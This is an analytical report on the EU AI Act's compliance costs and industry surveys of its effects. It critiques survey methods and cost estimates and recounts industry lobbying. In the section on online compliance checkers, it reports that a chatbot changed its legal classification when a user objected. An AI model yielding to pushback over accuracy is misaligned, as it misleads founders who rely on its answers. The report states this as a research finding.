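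According to The Star's *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group* (2022), the vast majority of the App Association's funding came from Apple. Four former employees described the company as dominant in shaping the association's policy positions, although Apple is not a member. Gizmodo put Apple's share at more than half of an estimated $9 million in sponsorship revenue in 2020. The share may have changed since these reports. Apple is also in a dispute with Brussels over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The association blames that law alongside the AI Act and the GDPR.

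The main results concern firms that develop AI products:

- 14% reported that regulations had significantly delayed product development, and 45% that they had delayed it somewhat. The association gives the total as 58%. Another 38% had seen no delay.
- 35% had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU requirements, and 60% had not.

Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, presented these as effects of AI regulation. But the results concern regulation in general, and only a few of the AI Act's duties applied when the firms answered. In explaining the delays, 21% of developers mentioned compliance and approval processes, 18% data privacy and security rules, and 16% regulatory uncertainty. Only 1% mentioned requirements for human oversight, one of the Act's central duties for high-risk systems. Users might regard some of the "downgraded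 features" as improvements. Among firms that had made changes, 63% had changed their handling of data, 61% their safety checks and 33% their disclaimers.

The association also promotes the survey as a transatlantic comparison. TechnoMetrica questioned 516 American firms for The App Association's *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), and 44% of the developers among them reported delays caused by regulation. They reported these delays even though the United States has no general AI law, so stricter European rules could explain at most the 14-point gap between the European and American figures. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the two panels are comparable, but it also includes the effects of the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and other differences between the two markets.

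British companies that sell only at home could have helped to separate these causes, because the United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR but no AI Act. But the association pooled all 123 British firms with the EU firms and published a single set of percentages for "EU/UK" companies. Since 22% of the sample is British, the 58% is not a figure for the EU alone.

The App Association left the answers that did not suit its argument out of its summary. In the full results, 61% of firms expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption. Some 59% thought additional rules would strengthen innovation, and 15% thought they would weaken it. More than four in five were at least somewhat confident that they could comply. According to one slide's heading, nearly two small firms report that regulation slows or blocks adoption for every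 one that sees a benefit. However, the answers listed under that heading range from "completely block" to no effect, plus "unsure", and none of them is a benefit.

Relying on the favourable answers would also be unwise. The respondents came from commercial online panels, and their answers about their own companies are hard to reconcile. About 45% reported yearly revenue below $1 million, but only 27% reported 20 or fewer staff, so at least 18% of the firms must have had more than 20 people and less than $48,000 in revenue per head. Start-ups funded by investors can have revenue that low, but 18% is a large share of the sample, and some respondents may have filled in the form carelessly.

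### The loss of $313,000

In its summary, The App Association argues that European firms miss out on savings when American companies release AI models late in Europe. It estimates the lost savings at $78,000 for a three-month delay and $313,000 for a year's delay. With lost revenue added, its estimate of the total loss is $109,000 to $375,000 per firm per year, a range it repeated in its press release.

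The method is in a footnote to the summary. It starts with the median firm's yearly revenue of $2.15 million, uses an average profit rate for the sector to estimate operating costs at $1.75 million, and multiplies those costs by four fractions.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Median operating costs per year | $1,750,000 |
| Share of AI users that save money through AI | × 0.85 |
| Share of firms that face delayed access | × 0.60 |
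| Share of savings that depend on the delayed models (assumed) | × 0.50 |
| Share of the loss that workarounds do not recover (assumed) | × 0.70 |
| Combined multiplier | 0.1785 |
| Loss from a 12-month delay with this formula | about $312,000 |
| The same, multiplied by the typical saving of 8.9% | about $28,000 |

The fractions estimate how many firms lose savings and what part of their savings they lose, but the formula leaves out how large those savings are. It therefore treats all operating costs as money that AI would have saved. In the full results, the median firm that saves money through AI cuts its costs by 8.9%. Multiplying by that figure reduces the estimated loss from a year's delay from about $312,000 to about $28,000, or 1.6% of operating costs.

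The published figure cannot be right. At 8.9%, the median firm saves about $156,000 a year with all the AI it uses, but the association's estimate of the loss from late models is twice that. TechnoMetrica's 73 slides contain the 8.9% and the other survey figures but no calculation of losses, so the association made the mistake.

For a three-month delay, the correction lowers the lost savings from $78,000 to about $7,000. With the association's own estimate of lost revenue, the average total loss per firm falls from between $109,000 and $375,000 a year to between $38,000 and $90,000.

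Even that is probably too high. The revenue part multiplies median revenue by 29%, the share of firms that lost clients or opportunities, and then by an assumed loss of 5–10%. But the summary describes lost clients as a problem for firms "caught in these slowdowns", about 60% of the sample. If the 29% refers only to those firms, about 17% of all firms lost clients or opportunities, and the total drops to roughly $26,000 to $65,000. The upper end also assumes that every delay lasts a full year, but 46% of firms reported minor delays and only 14% significant ones.

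Half the firms reported that delays had slowed their innovation. A defender of the association could argue that this does more harm than the lost cost savings, since a company that releases a product late may permanently lose its market. However, the formula doesn't include this harm, and the survey has no data for estimating it.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act causes the delays. To illustrate the problem, the association quotes a member, Mitchel Volkering of Vaic.at, complaining that Apple Intelligence and iPhone Mirroring reach Europe late or in reduced form. When Apple held those features back in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act.

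In the press release *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, The App Association's president, Morgan Reed, told American lawmakers to take note of the gap and avoid "a culture of compliance".

### 155 founders in 2026

CCIA's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026) takes its headline from the newest of the three surveys. CCIA is a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. DutchBasecamp, a Dutch organisation that supports start-ups, did the research and describes it as independent. CCIA's European office helped to launch it. Between February and June 2026, 155 founders and senior managers of technology companies answered the survey, and the researchers interviewed some founders at length.

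The answers about the previous twelve months were bleak:

- 58% had delayed entering another EU country
- 45% had paused or cancelled features
- 44% had lost deals or seen them delayed
- 24% had moved their headquarters or were considering it, mainly because of regulation.

All of these are reports of what companies did, except the last, which also includes what they thought. They are better evidence than the expectations from 2022 because a founder knows whether the company shelved a feature, though perhaps less reliably why.

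The 79% figure is weaker. CCIA describes it as the share of entrepreneurs on whose business the rules had a "major impact", and reports that 21% saw no material impact. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 79% apparently includes everyone who saw any material impact, even a moderate one.

DutchBasecamp found the respondents through its own network, partner organisations and an open invitation. A founder who has lost a deal over a compliance problem is more likely to accept such an invitation than one who has never thought about the subject. CCIA acknowledges in its notes to editors, at the bottom of the page, that the results are not an estimate for all EU start-ups, but the headline refers to "79% of Tech Founders".

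A comparison with the App Association's panel suggests that the choice of respondents matters a lot. Nearly a quarter of the founders in the 2026 survey had spent more than 30% of their budget on compliance. In the 2025 survey, the largest group (43%) expected a yearly burden of $5,000 to $25,000 or 50 to 200 hours of staff time, and only 5% expected more than $100,000 or 500 hours. The questions differ, but the answers are still far apart for two groups running small technology companies in Europe under much the same laws. Some of the founders DutchBasecamp interviewed worked in finance and digital health, where licences and certification cost money with or without AI.

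The survey also covered all of the EU's digital rules. The Next Web's *EU-Nough tech rules?*, which announced the launch event in Amsterdam, promised a discussion of scaling up technology companies across Europe, and the AI Act is only one part of that subject. Founders complained most often about differences between countries. More than half had avoided an EU country over regulatory concerns, and Electron Libre's *For tech startups, the European Single Market remains largely a fiction* concluded that fragmented rules troubled them more than strict ones. A single EU regulation is supposed to solve that problem, though national authorities still do most of the supervision under the AI Act.

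CCIA used the survey to argue its case in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the separate proposal to change the GDPR and other digital laws. According to Unlock Innovation's *Tech Founders Warn EU Digital Rulebook Is Slowing Innovation at Amsterdam Event* (2026), the survey's launch was part of CCIA's campaign to simplify EU technology rules. The founders were apparently more moderate than the campaign. Masha Moisseyeva, DutchBasecamp's managing director and the lead author, said that the founders wanted clear rules that work across the single market and were not asking the EU to lower its standards.

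ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports that the researchers traced much of the cost to not knowing what compliance would require, and that founders often mentioned future AI Act duties that did not yet apply to them. This uncertainty is the most credible complaint in the three surveys. The Lisbon start-up must decide now how to design software that it will still be selling in December 2027, while some of the standards and guidelines are unfinished.

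### Two surveys from Germany

Surveys of the wider economy avoid some of the problems of recruiting through founders' networks. In a survey of 604 companies published in September 2025 by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, 56% agreed that the AI Act brings more drawbacks than benefits (Bitkom, 2025). Only 215 of the companies used AI at the time, and few can have had any dealings with the Act, so much of that judgement was probably based on the law's reputation.

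A year later, 57% of German companies used AI, according to Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). That was nearly three times the share two years earlier, though nine in ten companies thought they were only at the beginning. Adoption on this scale makes it unlikely that the Act has scared German companies away from using AI. It shows little about companies that build AI, however, because a German firm that uses an American chatbot counts toward Bitkom's figure without helping any European developer.

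The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also surveyed companies in 2025, and no industry group paid for the survey. The companies said the challenges in using AI were lack of time, shortages of skilled staff and legal uncertainty, while resistance from employees played a minor part. A regulator has its own reasons to publish reassuring results, so its finding of legal uncertainty is notable. The GDPR and copyright may account for some of that uncertainty, and the shortages of time and skilled staff seem to be problems that no change to the AI Act would solve.

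### Plans to leave and actual moves

Of these survey findings, threats to leave Europe alarm politicians most. In 2022, 12–16% of AI start-ups threatened to leave or to stop working on AI. In DutchBasecamp's survey, the share threatening to leave was 24%, including those that had already moved. *'Europtimism' clashes with 1 in 3 founders wanting out* (Dembinski, 2026) reported in October that one in three founders was considering leaving, although half of investors thought that Europe had become more attractive.

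Far fewer companies have moved, judging by two official sources that ITPro cites. In January 2026, the European Investment Bank (the EU's lending arm) and the Commission found that roughly one in ten EU scale-ups, young companies that have already grown fast, had relocated abroad, about 85% of them to the United States. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, found that between 3.3% and 4.3% of start-ups with venture capital had moved their headquarters.

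| Figure | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop AI work or relocate (2022) | 113 AI start-ups in six countries | 12–16% |
| Have moved or are considering it (2026) | 155 founders and senior managers | 24% |
| Are considering leaving (2026) | European founders | about 33% |
| Have relocated abroad | EU scale-ups | about 10% |
| Have moved headquarters | Start-ups with venture capital | 3.3–4.3% |

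The rows measure different things, so dividing one by another does not give the share of threats that founders carry out. The official figures cover companies of all kinds and moves for any reason, and some of those moves will have happened before the AI Act existed. They may also miss companies whose founders started abroad. Even so, the difference between a third and a twenty-fifth is large enough to show that answering "considering" commits a founder to little, since most have thought about America at some point.

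The Joint Research Centre also found that start-ups with venture capital moved ten times as often as comparable firms without it, which implies a rate of about 0.3–0.4% for the latter. Both groups are subject to the same EU rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference. Venture investors want fast growth, large markets and a profitable exit, and the United States offers more of all three. Regulation could still be the deciding factor for a company that was already free to move, and the fund that transferred its first high-risk investment in 2022 is an example.

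Moving a company's headquarters abroad does not necessarily move its jobs. A founder who follows the advice to set up an American parent company may leave the engineers in Berlin, in which case Europe loses some future tax revenue and control over the company.

### How much weight the answers can bear

The surveys' largest weakness is the calendar. Every one of them that asked about regulation took place before most of the AI Act applied.

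| Survey | When companies answered | AI Act duties already in force |
|---|---|---|
| Liebl and Klein | October to December 2022 | None; the Act was a draft |
| The App Association | August to September 2025 | First bans, staff understanding of AI, new general-purpose models |
| Bitkom, on drawbacks and benefits | Published September 2025 | The same |
| DutchBasecamp and CCIA | February to June 2026 | The same |

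Few of the respondents were subject to the rules for AI models, and hardly any would want to use the banned practices. They could therefore report only preparation, worry and the effects of other laws. But worry can affect funding. Nine of the 15 investors surveyed in 2022 said they would focus on low-risk start-ups, according to Whittaker. If enough investors do this, high-risk start-ups could lose funding before they have written any documentation, even if it would have been easy to write.

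The surveys could also understate the harm, because only companies that exist can answer. Even a well-chosen sample of European start-ups would miss a founder who gave up on a medical product and took a job in a bank, or an American firm that decided not to sell in Europe.

Companies' survey answers are most useful for identifying which obligations cause trouble and where the law is unclear, because people in the company observe these directly. They are much less useful for measuring a law's effect on the economy, which requires comparing companies the law affects with similar ones it does not. The App Association came close to such a comparison with its British and American respondents, but then merged the British group into the American one.

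Survey organisers can now ask some firms about their experience of complying. The Kraków chatbot maker could already report the hours and money it has spent on the transparency duties, but the Lisbon start-up will have no comparable figures until the high-risk duties start.

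## Which duties do companies find hard to meet, and what do they cost?

In three projects in 2025, researchers interviewed companies about which duties worried them and why. The companies had trouble deciding whether a system is high-risk, complying with several laws at once, preparing without finished standards, and reassuring nervous customers.

Hacker and colleagues give the fullest account. They held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, including with SAP, BMW, the online bank N26 and the translation company DeepL. The German AI Association, a trade body, supported the work and opened its network to the researchers. The association also ran a study with the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an American venture capital firm. They interviewed 23 AI providers, including Mistral and the German defence company Helsing, about technical standards. Helsing is an odd choice,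 since the Act exempts purely military AI. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, summarises that study's results.

The third project had no trade body behind it. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom whom they knew through their own networks. Most worked in data analysis, IT security or business roles, and none was a machine-learning engineer. Five were confused about how the AI Act would affect them. Thirteen thought companies were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks, and five worried that fines for breaking the rules were too low or ineffective. Not everyone in the industry wants less regulation, even when they find the current rules unclear.

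With samples this small and hand-picked, the counts say little about European companies in general. The interviews are useful for the detail.

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

A company has to classify its system first, because the risk level determines nearly all of its duties. Jarek Kutylowski of DeepL told Hacker and colleagues that the definition of high-risk systems and the duties attached to it were "neither understandable nor feasible to implement". An industrial engineering company complained that the EU had not delivered the examples it promised of which systems count as high-risk and which do not.

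In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the Munich initiative appliedAI and several partner companies used the drafts of the AI Act to classify the risk of 106 AI systems from a public library of business examples.

| Business function | Systems | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Accounting and finance | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
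| Customer service | 14 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| IT and security | 11 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Marketing and sales | 14 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| All ten functions | 106 | 19 (18%) | 42 (40%) | 44 (42%) |

The remaining system, in IT and security, was possibly banned. Between 18% and 58% of the systems could have been high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. appliedAI assumed that cautious companies would treat unclear systems as high-risk, although its discussions with European institutions suggested that most of them could belong in the lower tier.

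The doubts came from particular words in the draft. Software that predicts machine failures is often not part of the machine, so it was unclear whether it could be a "safety component". Banks must by law look for money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether the software they use for this worked "on behalf of" the police. The line between recommending a task to an employee and allocating it was also unclear.

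The library was a set of illustrations, so the percentages do not describe the market. The law has also changed since. The final Act exempts some narrow tasks, and the AI Omnibus took many assisting and quality-checking components out of the high-risk group. The European Commission has also drafted examples in its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026.

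A newer study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), applied the final law to 628 German AI start-ups. A language model classified their products from public descriptions, and lawyers reviewed the results. The researchers could not classify 69 of the companies. Of the other 559, 25.4% had a high-risk product, 26.3% had only transparency duties, and 48.3% had neither. None was developing anything that the Act bans.

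The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The institute concludes that this estimate was too low, but it counted companies rather than applications and classified each company by its riskiest product. The 628 start-ups had 2,451 use cases between them. If each of the 142 high-risk companies had only one high-risk use case, about 6% of all use cases would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, since a recruitment start-up, for example, is likely to have several high-risk use cases.

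The institute also finished its work before the EU agreed on the AI Omnibus, and expected it to change only the dates. The final text narrowed the group of high-risk components too, so the 25.4% figure is probably a little too high now.

For founders, though, the share of companies is more relevant. About one in four German AI start-ups can expect the heavy duties, which supports the practitioners who say that most AI products carry few duties. Among 111 start-ups that build on generative AI, only 12% had high-risk duties, while 59% had transparency duties.

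*The hidden first step of AI Act compliance*, from appliedAI Institute for Europe, raises two further questions about classification: where one AI system ends and the next begins, and who is responsible for classifying it. BMW raised a version of this problem with Hacker and colleagues. A company that retrains a rented general-purpose model heavily enough becomes a model provider, with copyright and security duties that BMW thought only the original developer could fulfil. A recital in the Act (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) limits the company's duties to the changes it made, but the company still depends on the original developer for information.

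### Overlapping laws

Companies in regulated industries complained most about doing the same work twice. N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with one part of MaRisk, the German supervisor's rules on risk management in banks. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at Tiplu, which makes software for hospitals, said the Act also overlaps heavily with medical device law, and that human oversight was the only "really new" element.

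Both complaints are fair, but they are also evidence that the Act requires little that these companies do not already do. The law also makes some allowance for them. Under Article 17, a bank that follows the EU's rules on internal governance is treated as having met most of its duty to run a quality management system. Soeder wanted the existing assessor of medical devices to add the AI requirements to its checklist, and the Act is designed to work roughly that way. But when she spoke, no assessor had yet been authorised under the Act, so she could not know whether it would do so in practice.

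Some companies said that the AI Act conflicts or overlaps with other laws. BMW said that the AI Act and the GDPR define "biometric data" differently, so the same data could count as biometric under one law but not the other. Health technology companies pointed out that medical device law requires clinical evidence before a product gets its CE mark, whereas the AI Act seems to assume that the mark comes first. SAP expected to have to report a single incident separately under the AI Act, the Data Act (an EU law on sharing data) and cybersecurity law.

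The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, wanted official guidance on how to use sensitive personal data lawfully when testing for bias. To test whether its software marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, the Lisbon start-up needs to know which applicants belong to that minority, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The AI Act allows this use under strict safeguards, but a small firm without a lawyer might well skip the test and leave any bias undetected.

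### Missing standards

Eleven of the 15 professionals whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed said there were no adequate standards for trustworthy AI, and eight said that tools for assessing AI systems were missing. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that programmers know what to do with a technical standard but not with a law. Without a standard, a company has to decide for itself how accurate its system must be, usually with paid legal advice, and hope that the regulator agrees.

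The 23 providers in the standards study were as worried about having too many standards as too few. At the time, CEN and CENELEC were planning about 35, and companies estimated that each takes six to twelve months to put into practice. No company would need all 35, but a start-up with twelve staff cannot work on many at once. According to *Making digital regulation work*, complying through the standards would cost a small or medium-sized company at least about €200,000 a year.

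That is a forecast by companies that wanted fewer standards and a later deadline, and they made it before the standards were finished. They have since got the later deadline, as the high-risk rules now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The earlier date still applied when a legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that the standards would arrive in the same month as the duties. If applying a standard takes six to twelve months, as the companies estimate, the Lisbon start-up could still use one that appears in early 2027, but one that appears that autumn would again come too late.

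Industry may be partly to blame for the delay. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, thought many of the delays were closely linked to the companies themselves, and found it hypocritical that they cited the delays as a reason to reopen the law. His criticism applies much more to large firms, which supply many of the experts who write the standards, than to start-ups, which are seldom represented.

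### Nervous customers

Several companies told Hacker and colleagues that the Act affects them mainly through their customers, who worry about breaking rules that do not yet apply. Two of the companies' stories illustrate this, but both come from people who sell AI, and nobody has checked them with the customers.

Uncertainty about the Act may lead small companies to drop projects that it permits. Carsten Kraus, a German entrepreneur, said small clients hesitate over projects such as a camera that watches a machine operator's face and stops the machine if something seems wrong. They ask whether the EU allows this at all, and Kraus said that at many meetings people had no idea what they could and could not do. The camera would probably be legal, because the ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for safety, although it might count as high-risk.

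Tiplu's tool for helping doctors write letters runs on a large language model and is not a medical device. Soeder had seen invitations to bid that required the product to meet all present and future legal requirements "that may apply". No supplier can honestly promise that, but a large company can have its lawyers negotiate the clause, while a small one must either sign it or lose the contract.

Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the German recruitment technology company Empion, also met hesitant customers, but said their hesitation was not causing deals to fail. She said Empion had prepared early and could now answer their questions. Caution at Jungheinrich, a forklift maker, helped the largest suppliers. The company thought Microsoft and Adobe took their obligations seriously, but saw "major deficits" among smaller software vendors.

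### How companies are coping

Empion is a good test case because recruitment software is usually high-risk. Zerhusen said that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that the company had always regarded documentation as part of good engineering. Empion had already analysed its risks and tested its systems thoroughly. In the same interview, she called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies and put the Act at about a thousand pages, though the official text has 144. Both statements could be true if the difficulty lies in the first few months of reading and organising, which Empion had already done. But the exaggerated page count suggests that the Act's reputation is part of the burden.

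Zerhusen also said that companies that take the law seriously are at a disadvantage for now, because others ignore it while no authority enforces it. Jungheinrich was less worried by any single duty than by updating 20 to 50 documents whenever a system changes. SAP, which sells across Europe, had a reason to prefer the Act to 27 national laws, because a single law is easier to follow.

The time spent on compliance seems modest so far. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, surveyed 15 professionals in early 2026, and 47% spent less than ten hours a month working out which legal obligations apply to their projects and checking that they meet them. That covers the GDPR as well as the AI Act. Some expected the time to rise by 20–49%, and others by 50% or more, once the Act fully applies; a 50% increase would turn ten hours into fifteen.

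The 47% figure is weak evidence because it represents only seven of 15 people. Lai and colleagues recruited the participants through expert networks and social media. Two-thirds worked for organisations with at least 250 employees, and only a third worked in high-risk areas. Just one organisation had fully implemented the requirements and was monitoring them, so the low number of hours partly reflects how little companies had done. Some participants described doing AI Act work on a best-effort basis between deadlines.

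Companies that can't afford a lawyer often use free online checkers to find out which rules apply to their AI systems. One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They tested the eight that use questionnaires on six invented cases, including a CV-screening provider like the Lisbon start-up, and found the tools useful only for a first orientation.

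Ten of the 12 tools covered the bans and the high-risk classification, but only four or five covered each of the main technical duties, such as data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. None checked whether the user's answers made sense. In the 48 reports the questionnaires produced, an average of 65% of sentences contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely". Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction.

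Some tools gave wrong answers. One treated any real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers only its use by law enforcement in public places. For the same question, a chatbot called a system prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o but correctly called it high-risk when it ran on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot changed its answer when the user objected. A founder who relies on such a tool could abandon a legal product or, more dangerously, wrongly believe that a product complies. Tao and colleagues rated the European Commission's checker among the three strongest overall, but about 83% of the sentences in its reports contained hedging words.

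### What the Commission expected the Act to cost

Most of the cost figures in circulation trace back to one study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The Commission hired the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate what its planned law would cost. Andrea Renda, who led the project, had also sat on the Commission's expert group.

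The team estimated the cost of five requirements by listing the activities each would cause, estimating how long they take, and converting the time into money. The requirements cover training data, documents and record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. Together they came to 17% of the cost of an AI system, or roughly €29,000 for an average high-risk system, which the Commission priced at about €170,000.

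The 17% is an upper limit because it assumes that the company does none of the required work already. Almost all companies test their software for accuracy before selling it, and many already keep technical documents. Cost studies therefore usually subtract the cost of what a business would do anyway. The real figure depends on how much of this work the company did before the law.

The Commission's figures, in the memorandum that accompanied its April 2021 proposal, are much lower. It expected a provider to pay €6,000–7,000 per high-risk system to meet the requirements and another €3,000–7,500 to have its compliance verified. It separately estimated that human oversight would cost the organisation using the system €5,000–8,000 a year. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, noted that the Commission used the CEPS study as its main source but left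 out some categories of cost, and advised readers to treat the two documents as separate sources.

The biggest cost is the quality management system that every provider of high-risk systems needs, which is not included in the 17% figure. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimates that setting one up from nothing costs €193,000–330,000, and maintaining it costs about €71,400 a year. A company that already has such a system, as most makers of medical devices do, would pay only to extend it.

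| Item | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Five requirements, CEPS study | about €29,000 per system | The company does none of the work already |
| Requirements, Commission | €6,000–7,000 per system | Some categories of cost left out |
| Verification, Commission | €3,000–7,500 per system | An average system worth €170,000 |
| Human oversight, Commission | €5,000–8,000 a year | Paid by the deployer |
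| New quality management system, CEPS study | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | The company has none |

These estimates all predate the final text, whose simplified rules for small firms should lower the cost. But wages have risen since 2021, and the researchers could not know how complicated the standards would be. The €200,000 a year that providers expected to spend on standards is nearly three times the 2021 estimate for maintaining a quality management system. The gap could mean that CEPS's estimate was too low or that companies were exaggerating, and nobody can tell which until some companies have complied.

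### Where the €31 billion came from

In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the Act, newspapers reported that it could cost Europe's economy tens of billions of euros. Their source, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), estimated the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington.

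Mueller attributed the number to the Commission's impact assessment, but it came from the CEPS study, and CEPS objected. Its researchers worked out that Mueller had probably multiplied their 17% by the highest forecast of total AI investment in Europe from 2021 to 2025. Dividing €31 billion by 17% gives about €182 billion of investment.

The step that makes the result so large is applying the 17% to all of that money. The five requirements bind only high-risk systems, which the CEPS study took to be 10% of the total. The cost changes in direct proportion to that share:

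| Share of AI spending that bears the full 17% | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 100% (Mueller) | €31 billion |
| 58% (appliedAI's 2023 upper limit) | €18 billion |
| 25% (share of German start-ups with a high-risk product) | €7.9 billion |
| 10% (CEPS study) | €3.1 billion |
| 5% (the Commission's lower limit) | €1.6 billion |

The middle rows are only a rough guide, because they use shares of systems or companies, not shares of spending. Even so, no count of high-risk systems is close to 100%. The other mistake was to apply the full 17% to every company, as if none had tested or documented anything before the law. Correcting that would lower the figure in every row of the table.

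CEPS was defending its own work, which the Commission had paid for, but the text of the Act confirms its main point that the requirements apply to high-risk systems. Mueller recognised this too, but then classed whole sectors, such as education, finance and health, as high-risk, and arrived at €3.4 trillion of economic activity. The Act covers particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it treats software that marks exams as high-risk, but not software that plans the timetable.

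The predicted fall in investment of almost 20% has a similar problem. If high-risk systems attract 10% of AI investment, losing all that investment would cut the total by only 10%. To cause a fall of almost 20%, the Act would also have to deter investment in many products that it barely regulates. Kraus's hesitant clients show that this can happen, but Mueller's multiplication does not measure this effect.

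CEPS was right that €31 billion was a gross exaggeration, but its own figure of €3.1 billion is not a reliable total. It leaves out quality management systems, which cost a small provider far more than the five requirements do, so it understates the cost to the companies that would pay the most.

Mueller's other well-known figure is more accurate. In the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS suspected that he had added its highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to a year's maintenance at €71,400. The total is correct for a firm that has no such system and pays the maximum. But Mueller applied it to firms that "deploy" a high-risk system, and only providers need a quality management system.

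### The bill for a small firm

The CEPS study, as quoted by the appliedAI Institute, also estimated that a company of 50 people with a single high-risk product would spend €216,000–319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance. Most of that must be for the quality management system, since the five requirements come to only about €29,000.

The table applies the 2021 estimates to the three invented companies. The Kraków chatbot maker has transparency duties but no high-risk product, so the CEPS study's five requirements do not apply to it. Its figure assumes ten hours of work a month at €50 an hour, in line with what the less burdened half of Lai and colleagues' respondents reported.

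| Company | Estimated cost | Share of yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon start-up, no quality management system | €216,000–319,000 in the first year | 11–16% |
| The same start-up in later years | about €71,400 a year | 3.6% |
| The same start-up if it already had such a system | €9,000–29,000 for the product | 0.5–1.5% |
| Kraków chatbot maker, no high-risk product | about €6,000 a year | under 0.1% |
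| Manufacturer near Stuttgart, as user of the Lisbon software | €5,000–8,000 a year | under 0.01% |

The first row probably overstates what a twelve-person company would pay, because the estimate is for a firm four times as large and predates the simplified rules for small firms. But some costs, such as reading the law and writing the procedures, are not much lower for a smaller company. Even half the lower figure, €108,000, would be more than 5% of the start-up's turnover, and the start-up may not yet make a profit. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana Technologies, told Hacker and colleagues that a start-up in a high-risk field has to hire its chief technology officer and its regulatory officer on the same day.

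The chatbot maker pays far less. Adding a notice and a machine-readable mark is a small engineering job, and much of the work is keeping a record and answering customers' questions.

The Lisbon start-up's bill is also larger than its maximum fine for most breaches. That fine is €60,000, which is less than a year's maintenance of a quality management system. Ignoring the law would still be unwise, because an authority can also order a company to take a non-compliant product off the market, and a customer such as the manufacturer would be unlikely to buy recruitment software without a CE mark.

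The quality management system serves the whole firm, so a company that sells more high-risk products pays less for each one. A large software company with twenty such products could spread a set-up cost of €330,000 over all of them, at €16,500 each, while a start-up with one product has to recover the whole sum from it. This is the best evidence for the complaint that the Act favours large companies, and it comes from the Commission's own consultants.

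## What did industry's objections change in the law?

European companies took these complaints to the EU, which amended the Act in July 2026. They got much of the delay they had asked for and some lighter paperwork. The EU rejected several other requests, tightened a few rules, and has yet to settle the change to the GDPR that AI developers wanted.

### The letters of 2023 and 2025

Industry's first big protest came on 30 June 2023, while the Act was still a draft. More than 150 executives signed an open letter to the European Parliament, which had adopted its version two weeks earlier. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023) lists the chief executives of Renault and Siemens among those who signed, along with Meta's chief AI scientist. The signatories objected mainly to the Parliament's plan to regulate foundation models regardless of how they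 were used. They warned that companies would move abroad, investors would pull out and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity. They asked for a law of "broad principles", with an expert body that could adapt as the technology changed.

They did not get that law, because the December 2023 deal made the rules for general-purpose models binding. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, had told Shin he did not expect the letter to change much. He also thought start-ups would suffer most, because companies like Google have "an armada of lawyers".

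On 3 July 2025, the heads of 46 European companies and associations asked the Commission to pause implementation of the AI Act for two years. Until then, lobbying against the Act had come mainly from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter, now lists 58 signatories, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral and the German and Dutch start-up associations. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the initiative, and its policy arm co-ran the study of 23 AI providers that estimated how long each standard takes to put into practice.

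The signatories wanted the pause to cover the high-risk duties, due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, due within a month. They argued that companies could not reasonably comply while the standards, the guidelines and the Code of Practice were unfinished.

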